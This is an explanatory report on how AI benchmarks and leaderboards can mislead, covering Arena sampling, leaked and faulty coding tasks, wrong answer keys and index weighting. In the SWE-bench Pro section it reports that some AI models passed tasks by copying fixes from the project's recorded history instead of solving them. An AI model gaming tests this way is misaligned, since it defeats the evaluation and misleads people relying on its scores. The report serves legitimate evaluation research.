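Arena doesn't show all models equally often. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in about 34% of all battles, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

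Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not about 9%. If open-weight models such as Llama count as open, the paper's own figures add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Arena says it shows the best models more often so that visitors get good answers, and that big labs often have several of them.

The data matter because a lab that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it, and the prompts repeat. Cohere received 7.3% of its December 2024 prompts again, word for word, in January. To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.

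| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, with no improvement on MMLU. An equal shift in human votes would be worth about 200 rating points. Arena objects that no humans voted in this experiment. Rankings on ArenaHard normally match Arena's closely, but they may not once a model has been trained on Arena's own prompts. The experiment also doesn't show that any lab trained its models this way. It is good evidence that a model can learn from Arena data what this kind of test rewards, but weak evidence about the size of the effect on Arena.

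Removing models can also distort the ratings of those that remain. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that all contests take place under the same conditions, but users' requests change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% in about a year and a half. A retired model keeps a rating based on old requests, and its old results still affect the other models' ratings. In a simulation of four models where requests gradually shifted from one type of task to another, retiring one model halfway changed the final order of all four. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, but its reply didn't address the simulation.

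### What Arena has changed since

In September 2025 Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for models that it had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has collected enough new votes, which corrects for the luck involved in picking the highest-scoring of several variants. This rule is stricter than Arena's original plan, which was to use the label only when more than 10 variants were tested in parallel.

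LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* now says that every developer may test multiple variants before release. The April 2026 version also requires a listed model to stay available for at least 30 days after launch. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

None of this meets the paper's main demand, that Arena publish every variant's score and cap the number of variants each lab can test at once, for example at three. Arena still shares results for unreleased models privately with their developers, and the public table lists only released models. Readers therefore can't tell whether a listed model was a lab's only candidate or the best of thirty.

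### How few votes can decide first place

A narrow lead can depend on very few votes. Suppose 10,000 decisive votes compare the top two models directly. A 7-point lead corresponds to about 5,101 votes against 4,899, so it would be erased if 101 people had voted the other way. With a 1-point lead, 15 would be enough. A few careless voters could unintentionally change which model ranks first, and filters can't remove all of them.

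Vote rigging is another risk. Singh and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 that found people could inflate a model's rank on voting sites, in one case at low cost. Arena limits votes per internet address, screens for bots and looks for suspicious patterns. Outsiders can't check how well this works, because Arena processes the data before releasing any of it.

### What the votes measure

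A voter's preference may be what matters for a poem or a birthday message, but someone who asks a factual question often doesn't know the answer, and so can't tell whether a confident reply is correct. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluations favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities improved the judgments of language models but didn't significantly improve those of crowd workers.

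Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected from coin tosses if every vote picked a winner. The company makes its own benchmarks and judged for itself which answers were better, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Random mistakes by voters would also affect the rankings less than the figure suggests, because they mostly cancel out over many votes, although a shared preference for answers that look impressive does not.

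Voters' preferences can differ widely from test scores. The three models that led the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026 appear in reverse order in Arena's November table, with Gemini 3 Pro 24th, Claude Opus 4.5 47th and GPT-5.2 108th, all at their highest-ranked settings. GPT-5.2 ranks below GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025. Some of these ratings may rest on older votes, but a three-way reversal with gaps this wide is unlikely to be chance. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined Arena in February 2026, is one point above Claude Fable 5.2, so Arena's voters barely distinguish between two models released many months apart.

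Different voters can also produce different rankings. Showdown, a rival ranking, asks people to compare answers during their ordinary chats. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second in September 2025. Arena's November 2026 table reverses their order, with Claude Opus 4.1 92nd and GPT-5 Chat 126th. Arena's visitors have tended to be software developers, and Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer.

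A vote on two short answers is also a poor guide to long tasks, such as building a program over several hours. In June 2026 Arena launched a separate ranking for these, Agent Arena, which tracks what happens during the work, including whether users download the files, complain or ask for another try. These measures also need careful design. Until the autumn, one rewarded models for fixing a mistake after the user corrected them, and another for recovering quickly from a failed command. A model that made no mistakes got no credit on either, so Arena changed both, and many models moved in the second ranking.

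## Training toward the test, leaked questions and faulty questions

GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021, includes this one: James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week, so how many pages does he write in a year? Suppose a new model gives the right answer, 624, and the previous version didn't. There are four possible reasons:

- The question and its answer were in the training data, and the model memorised them.
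- The lab trained the model on thousands of similar problems, so it knows the format and the usual steps.
- The lab tried several versions of the model on GSM8K and released the one with the highest score.
- The model has become better at reasoning about quantities, whatever form the problem takes.

The score rises in all four cases, so it takes other evidence to tell them apart.

| Reason for the higher score | New questions of the same kind | A different test of the same ability | Other signs |
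|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | The model can recite questions or answers |
| Training on similar tasks | Gain remains | Gain shrinks | The lead shrinks when rivals get the same training |
| Choosing the best-scoring version | Lucky part disappears | Lucky part disappears | The lab tried many versions, as Meta did on Arena |
| Real improvement | Gain remains | Gain remains | The lead survives equal training |

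A lab that wants a good programming model has to train it on programming, so training on tasks similar to those in a benchmark isn't cheating. But it distorts a ranking when one lab's training fits the test more closely than its rivals' does. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call such training "training on the test task" and argue that it may explain why one model family seems better than another.

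A lab can train toward a test without using any of its questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trains a classifier on those scores and uses it to select training text from a pool over a thousand times larger. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so a search for copied questions would probably find little.

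Such searches still help against leaks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. But outsiders rarely have the training data to run such a check. A position paper, *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, looked at 30 models and found that developers had published the overlap, or the data needed to measure it, for only nine.

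### What models remembered from SWE-bench Verified

The software projects behind SWE-bench Verified are public, so any lab may collect the original fixes as training data. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by filtering an older set of tasks, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

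OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to find out what the other model had memorized. For the most serious cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

All three models had memorized details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced an official fix from part of one sentence of the task description. Opus 4.5 named the right file and function for another task and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

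Memory can also help a model pass a test it would otherwise fail. One task's hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that this parameter was added to the software around version 4.1, and planned its solution accordingly. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, far more than the gaps between the leaders.

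OpenAI's audit is strong evidence that models from three labs had seen some of the tasks or fixes, but it isn't evidence that any lab trained on the benchmark deliberately, because ordinary copies of the projects' code contain the same fixes. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can use the audit to correct the ranking.

### Tests that reject correct answers

The same audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One test, for example, required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single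 bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three. The other seven tasks had other problems.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which a strong model kept failing, and not to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed all of them and passed everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

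Faulty tests also increase the advantage a model gets from leaks. If a test requires a function to be called "get_annotation" but the question doesn't give that name, a model has to guess it unless it has memorized the official fix.

### SWE-bench Pro, the recommended replacement

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder set from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. OpenAI had found fewer signs of leaks there, and no model could recite a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to the new test, which it called "a clearer signal" in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But an objection, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, appeared on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's announcement.

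OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the counts exclude any broken tasks it missed.

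The best score on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model therefore passed about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The agents counted fewer broken tasks, which lowers that minimum to 56.

Incomplete solutions could explain some of those passes, because for about 69 tasks the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little. That leaves at least 36 broken tasks that the model passed some other way, perhaps by guessing what the tests required, remembering the fix or finding it. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because some models copied the solution from the project's recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

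Replacing SWE-bench Pro with a new test, DeepSWE, changed the index's ranking. OpenAI's coding program Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. With DeepSWE, its total rose from 65 to 76. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73, and one point behind Claude Code running Fable 5.

OpenAI therefore had something to gain when it declared SWE-bench Pro unreliable. It had also retired SWE-bench Verified while entries running Claude Opus 4.5 led the public table. This is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources. One commenter on the LessWrong post audited all of SWE-bench Pro and judged 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable, a share lower than OpenAI's estimate of 30% but still large. Artificial Analysis dropped the test before OpenAI published its audit. In the February audit, OpenAI reported leaks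 in its own model and published examples that others can check. The case against both benchmarks therefore holds even for a reader who distrusts OpenAI, though the 30% figure depends on OpenAI's judgment.

OpenAI didn't name another replacement in July. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that the field as a whole has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful benchmarks.

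### How wrong answer keys reorder a table

Wrong answer keys can change the ranking as well as the scores, because a wrong key can reward one system and penalise another. One question in BIRD, a benchmark on which systems turn questions into database queries, asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The query in the answer key also counts kindergarten, so a system that correctly leaves it out can fail while one that makes the same mistake passes.

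For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's public development set and corrected the errors by hand. They then reran 16 systems on both versions. Some systems moved by as many as nine places. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

Before the corrections, the ranking on the 100 questions closely matched the ranking on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation between the 100-question rankings before and after the corrections was only 0.32, which is not statistically significant with 16 systems. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the corrected order is uncertain. But sampling error can't explain a 19-point rise on the same 100 questions.

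*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many answers in the whole development set are wrong. Four language models answered every question. If the models agree with each other but not with the answer key, the key is probably wrong. The software combines this with other clues, such as whether the query for a "how many" question counts something, and learns which model to trust on each kind of query.

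The software flagged 37.2% of the questions. Some of those flags are false alarms, and some errors escape it, so Zhou and colleagues corrected the figure using 200 questions that they had checked by hand:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate)/(detection rate − false alarm rate)

With a detection rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 9%, the estimated share of faulty questions is about 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%. The estimate is for the version the BIRD team released in November 2025 after an expert review. Zhou and colleagues had found errors in 68 of the 200 questions in an earlier version, and 47 of those remained in the November version.

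They then worked out how big a gap between two systems has to be to survive this many errors. Correcting one question can change each system's score by 1/N, where N is the number of questions, so it can change the gap by at most 2/N. If e questions are wrong and each correction changes the gap by the maximum amount in a random direction, the standard deviation of the total change is:

σ = 2√e/N

With 564 wrong answers among 1,534 questions, σ is 3.10 points. Multiplying σ by 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% threshold of 5.09 points. All 20 systems below the leader are within that margin, so the data aren't enough to distinguish the leader from any of them.

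Zhou and colleagues call this a worst case. When two systems give the same answer, as they often do, correcting the key doesn't change the gap between them. If only 30% of the corrections changed the gap, each by 1/N, the threshold would fall to about 1.4 points. But the formula also assumes that the corrections favour each system about equally often. If one system tends to be right where the key is wrong, as CHESS apparently was, the corrections add up in its favour, and even a gap of more than 5.09 points could reverse. The threshold is therefore a rough guide, but it shows that errors in the key can matter more than sampling error, which is about 1 point per score on a set this large.

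### Whether the order survives a new test

Researchers can also write new questions in the same way as the old ones and see whether the ranking changes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for two image-recognition benchmarks that developers had tuned their models on for almost ten years. For the larger one, ImageNet, they collected photos from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions and built a new test of 10,000 images.

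Scores fell by 11 to 14 points, and Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true score on old kind of image) + (true score on old kind − true score on new kind) + (true score on new kind − new score)

A "true score" here is a model's average score over all possible images of that kind. The first part is the effect of tuning toward the old test, the second is any difference in difficulty between the two sets, and the third is chance error, which is at most about one point with 10,000 images.

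If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had had the most opportunities to tune them. In fact, the better models lost less. The new scores closely followed this line:

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A model that scores 60% on the old test scores 13.6 points lower on the new one, and a model that scores 80% drops by 11.4 points. The order of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could almost exactly reproduce the old scores by choosing only the easiest images.

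This is good evidence that a ranking can stay reliable even after years of choosing models by their test scores. But the order was stable across models whose old scores ranged from 35% to 83%, and models that were nearly tied at the top still changed places. The leader on the old test, with 82.9%, fell to third on the new one, and the fourth-placed model, with 82.5%, rose to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new test.

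A language model's training text may include the test, a risk that hardly arose with ImageNet. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The new set, GSM1k, closely matched the old one. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes.

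Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi models and the French lab Mistral's models did worse on them, as did many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. Models that were more likely to generate the text of the old problems also tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But the strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored about the same on both sets. Even the models with large drops could do some of the maths; Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

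The GSM1k result and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified are compatible. A strong model gains little from having seen a school maths problem it can solve anyway. It gains much more when the task is faulty and remembering the official fix is the easiest way to pass. Leaks are therefore most likely to affect the order of the leaders on benchmarks where many of the remaining tasks are faulty.

### Giving every model the same preparation

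New questions in an old format can't reveal training on similar tasks, because a model trained on thousands of practice problems does well on both the old and new questions. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) deal with this by giving every model the same practice. They trained each of 61 open models on the practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks before testing it on that benchmark.

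They measured how well the rankings on two benchmarks agree with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order)/all pairs

Without the extra training, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so about 76% of model pairs were in the same order on any two benchmarks, on average (ignoring ties). With the training, the average τ rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two maths benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

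So these rankings disagreed partly because the models differed in preparation, not just in ability. The result also helps explain why the ImageNet ranking was so stable. Image classifiers had mostly learned from the same standard set of photos, while each language model learns from its own mixture of text, which the developer often keeps secret.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, also found that the choice of practice questions changed one model's score on a maths test by more than 16 points. Their own method needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often.

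Wang and Heckel used this method on an open maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and on versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In the published results, those versions scored 27 points higher than the original on average. After all the models had the same practice, the gap almost vanished, but versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead.

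The scores behind the 27-point gap came from different papers, so differences in test settings may account for some of it. The practice may also have taught the original model something useful about maths, in which case the other versions' advantage was real but easy to acquire. Either way, the published scores exaggerated how much their developers had achieved.

These experiments used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in the 61-model study. Outsiders can't easily repeat them on the leading commercial models, because they would need to retrain the models and the labs keep the parameters private. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt acknowledge that a company that wants to use a model without further training should look at the ordinary score. Their method of preparing models equally is more informative for someone who plans to train a model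 further or wants to know which lab's model is the better starting point for that training.

### Private questions and who can see them

The usual defence against leaks is a held-out test set, whose questions or answers the operator keeps private. But the questions don't stay completely private once testing starts. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Scale AI had to send the problems to the companies' servers. Zhang, Da and colleagues believed companies typically don't train on such data, but they held back a few extra problems in case they were wrong.

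Keeping test questions private also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Researchers could count the faulty tasks in SWE-bench and in BIRD's development set because those tasks are public, but outsiders cannot directly count the errors in the hidden test set used for BIRD's official ranking.

Zhou and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of errors in the hidden set. They calculated that if the hidden set were clean, its ranking of 30 leading systems should agree only loosely with the ranking on the faulty public set, with a τ of about 0.41. The actual value was 0.66, perhaps because the hidden set contains similar errors that benefit the same systems. But they concede that their calculation may exaggerate the uncertainty in the public ranking. This is quite possible, because the calculation starts from the same worst-case assumption as the 5.09-point threshold.

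A benchmark operator that keeps its questions private can promise to publish them later, so that outsiders can check old results. Scale AI committed to releasing GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. Once the questions are public, the set is no longer safe to use for new models.

Some labs can also have more access to a private test than others. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems from Epoch AI. In January 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced a record score on it, Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and admitted that it should have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems more about the arrangement.

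Even if OpenAI kept its promise, access could still help it. Without training on the problems, a lab that has them can use them to choose between versions of a model or to decide what other training material to collect. Rivals without access can't do either. This doesn't show that OpenAI gained an unfair advantage, but outsiders had to take the word of the two organisations that made the agreement.

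Epoch then began setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If an OpenAI model does much worse on these than on the roughly 250 others, access to the other solutions may have helped it. But with only 50 reserved problems, the difference would have to be about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant for a model that solves half of them. The reserved problems might also be harder. Testing rival labs' models on both groups would help show whether they are, since harder problems should lower those models' scores too.

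## Whether one number can order the strongest models

Even a benchmark with sound questions that no lab has seen covers only one kind of task. Averaging several benchmarks into a composite index makes sense if they largely measure the same thing. They do across the full range of models, but their scores agree much less among the few strongest.

### What the benchmarks have in common

On a chart of scores on two benchmarks, each model is a point. If good models do well on both, the points form a long, thin cloud that slopes upward. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is its first principal component, which is a weighted sum of its scores. The second component is its position at right angles to the first. Twelve benchmarks give twelve components, sorted by how much the models differ along each one.

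Analysts usually rescale every benchmark to a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more because of its units. Twelve rescaled benchmarks have a total variance of 12, so a component's share of the total is its variance divided by 12.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied this method to the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Each row was a model at one reasoning setting, and 96 rows had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component had a variance of 9.53, or 79.4% of the total, and the second had 0.91, or 7.6%.

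The 79.4% is mostly another way of stating how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair of the twelve benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be:

share = (1 + 11r)/12

A correlation of 0.78 gives a share of 80%, and the average rank correlation in Zhu's data is 0.79.

Factor analysis is a related method that treats each score as the result of hidden abilities:

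score = loading × general ability + effects of other shared abilities + a part specific to the test

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the general ability. Factor analysis is meant to explain only what the tests share, while principal components also include some of what is specific to each test and some chance error. The analyst has to decide how many factors to keep. Zhu kept a factor only if its variance was higher than in 95% of random data sets of the same size. The first factor's variance was 9.53, far above its threshold of 1.79. The second's was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. Earlier studies that Zhu cites used other tests and rules and found three factors in one set of models and eight in another, so the number depends partly on the method.

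A strong common factor may reflect model size rather than a single mental ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied an older leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for size. That factor disappeared when Kearns explicitly included size in the analysis.

Labs seldom publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu looked at release dates instead, which accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, the general factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7 points. Still, part of the general factor reflects the fact that newer models tend to be better at everything, which doesn't help in choosing between two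 models released in the same month.

### Whether a single score misses anything

Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or customer service. Zhu tested in two ways whether these "economic" benchmarks measure something that a general score misses.

The structural test looked for a separate factor behind the four benchmarks after removing the time trend. It found none, because only one factor met the criterion. When Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, the economic benchmarks grouped together on one of them, but the three factors were strongly correlated.

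In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, and the improvement was almost the same when Zhu kept only one row per model.

The two tests disagree partly because their thresholds differ. One requires a second factor to explain more variance than it would in random data, which is hard to show with 96 rows, while the other requires only that predictions become slightly more accurate. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to economic tasks. A single average captures most of the differences between models but loses some detail about their strengths and weaknesses.

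The predictive result holds for linear methods, which predicted best, but methods based on decision trees did better with the single average. Zhu also left the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors. Hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test of whether they add anything.

Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, identified a second component in 2025. Models that score high on it are strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics. Zhu's data could hardly have shown the weakness in vision, because Zhu left out the only benchmark focused on images. Including it would have reduced the number of complete rows from 96 to at most 66.

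No analysis of scores can detect an ability that none of the tests measure. Artificial Analysis says its index is mainly text-based and in English, and that it tests vision, speech and other languages separately. If models differ more in those abilities, the general factor would explain less of the variation in scores on a broader set of tests.

### Why agreement weakens at the top

Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.90 across all models. On the rescaled scores, the relation between them is:

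score on B = 0.9 × score on A + remainder

The remainder is everything that affects B but not A, including special skills and chance error. Its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. Across all models, the part B shares with A has a standard deviation of 0.9, about twice as large, so A is a good guide to B.

Now keep only a group of leading models whose scores on A are a fifth as spread out. The shared part shrinks to 0.18, while the remainder is still 0.44. The correlation within this group is:

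r(group) = u × r/√(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here u is the group's spread on A divided by the original spread. When u = 0.2, the correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.38.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that both tests put two randomly chosen models in the same order is:

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This falls from 86% to 62%, and guessing at random would give 50%. The table also shows the result for a starting correlation of 0.79, the average in Zhu's data.

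| Spread of the group | Correlation, starting at 0.90 | Same order | Correlation, starting at 0.79 | Same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.90 | 86% | 0.79 | 79% |
| Half | 0.72 | 76% | 0.54 | 68% |
| A fifth | 0.38 | 62% | 0.25 | 58% |
| A tenth | 0.20 | 56% | 0.13 | 54% |

These figures assume that scores on the tests are linearly related and that the scatter around that line is as large for the leaders as for everyone else. If labs all tune their best models toward the same tests, the scatter may be smaller among the leaders, and the tests would then agree more often. The figures also assume that the leaders' scores follow a bell curve, which isn't exactly true of a group taken from the top of a ranking. The one-fifth figure is an illustration, since the true value depends on which models count as leaders.

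The calculation also assumes that the group was chosen by its scores on A. If the leaders' underlying ability, rather than their scores on A, varies a fifth as much, the correlation falls further, to 0.26, and the two tests agree on 59% of pairs. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but a high correlation across all models is weak evidence about the order of the top few.

Averaging several tests makes the ranking more reliable, which is a good reason to prefer an index to any one of its parts. If nine tests have unrelated remainders, the remainder of their average has a ninth of the variance. When the leaders' ability varies a fifth as much as that of all models, a single test puts a pair of them in the right order 67% of the time, and the average of nine such tests does so 84% of the time. But the remainders of real tests are probably related. A model that is unusually good at coding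 has an advantage on every coding test, and averaging several of them doesn't remove it.

Special strengths can matter more than general ability among the leaders. In Zhu's data, the first component has a variance of 9.53 and the second 0.91. If the leaders' spread on the first component is a fifth of the full spread, their variance on it is a twenty-fifth as large, or 0.38. If they differ as much on the second component as other models do, their variance on that one is still 0.91, more than twice as large. Some of that 0.91 is chance error, but the rest would come from real differences in what the models are good at, which a single number can't show.

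### When a test stops separating the leaders

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.68% on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, before Artificial Analysis dropped it in January. Zhu cites a study of sixty benchmarks that found nearly half were saturated.

A simple model shows how the information disappears. Suppose a model's chance of solving a question depends on its ability a and the question's difficulty b:

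p = 1/(1 + e^(b − a))

If two models differ slightly in ability, by d, their expected scores differ by about d × p(1 − p). Dividing that gap by the standard error of a score on n questions, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives:

gap/standard error = d × √(n × p(1 − p))

The product p(1 − p), where p is the share of questions a model solves, is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. Detecting the same difference in ability therefore takes 5.3 times as many questions at 95% as at 50%, and nearly 13 times as many at 98%. This increase is smaller on a real benchmark whose questions vary in difficulty, because a few hard ones still separate the strongest models. But those few may include many of the faulty questions, as happened on SWE-bench Verified.

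Operators can replace a saturated test or remove its easy questions. Artificial Analysis left 30 of CritPt v2's 70 research-level physics questions out of its index because seven frontier models had solved them on all five attempts (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the other 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%.

That 11-point gap is 4.4 questions. If both models would solve all 30 removed questions, the gap on the full set would also be 4.4 questions, but only 6.3 points. Removing questions that every model solves makes the same difference count 1.75 times as much in the index, without adding any information about which model is better.

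### How weights can change the order

Suppose an index weights four categories equally, and model A leads model B by half a point. The operator then moves ten percentage points of weight from the first category to the third.

| Category | Model A | Model B | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 50 | 25% | 15% |
| Second | 50 | 55 | 25% | 25% |
| Third | 40 | 50 | 25% | 35% |
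| Fourth | 50 | 43 | 25% | 25% |
| Total with old weights | 50.0 | 49.5 | | |
| Total with new weights | 48.0 | 49.5 | | |

B now leads by 1.5 points, although neither model has changed. The effect of any such move is:

change in A's lead = weight moved × (A's lead in the category that gains − A's lead in the category that loses)

Here that is 0.10 × (−10 − 10), or −2 points. Moving 2.5 percentage points of weight would have produced a tie. Only a model that scores at least as well as its rival in every category never falls behind it, whatever the weights.

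The scale of each test matters as well as its official weight. AA-Briefcase, on which models work through simulated multi-week office projects, produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis converts it with this formula:

contribution = (Elo − 500)/2000, kept between 0 and 1

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a rating of 1812 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 1609. On the company's scale of 500 to 2500, the 203-point gap becomes about 10 percentage points, which adds 1.5 points to the index at a weight of 15%. On a scale of 1000 to 2000, the same gap would have added 3 points. No single scale is correct, so choosing one is in effect another choice of weights.

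### Four versions in three months

Artificial Analysis changed its index three times between early September and late October 2026. In the figures below, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 run at their "max" settings, and a fallback model answers some of the prompts sent to Fable.

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Weight on private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, August | 61 | 66 | About 20% |
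| 4.2, 4 September | 55 | 57 | 40% |
| 4.3, September | 53 | 53 | 45% |
| 5.0, 27 October | 57 | 49 | 60% |

Fable went from five points ahead to eight points behind. Its own score fell by 17 points, so scores from different versions can't be compared. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a score of 49, ten points behind Carbon's 59.

These are the weights in percent. Version 4.1.1 kept the weights of version 4.1 and mainly changed the graders.

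| Test | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional documents) | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking (bank customer service) | 14 | 5 | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA (tasks across business software) | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 16 | 10 | 10, new version | 10 |
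| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | – | – | – | 15 |
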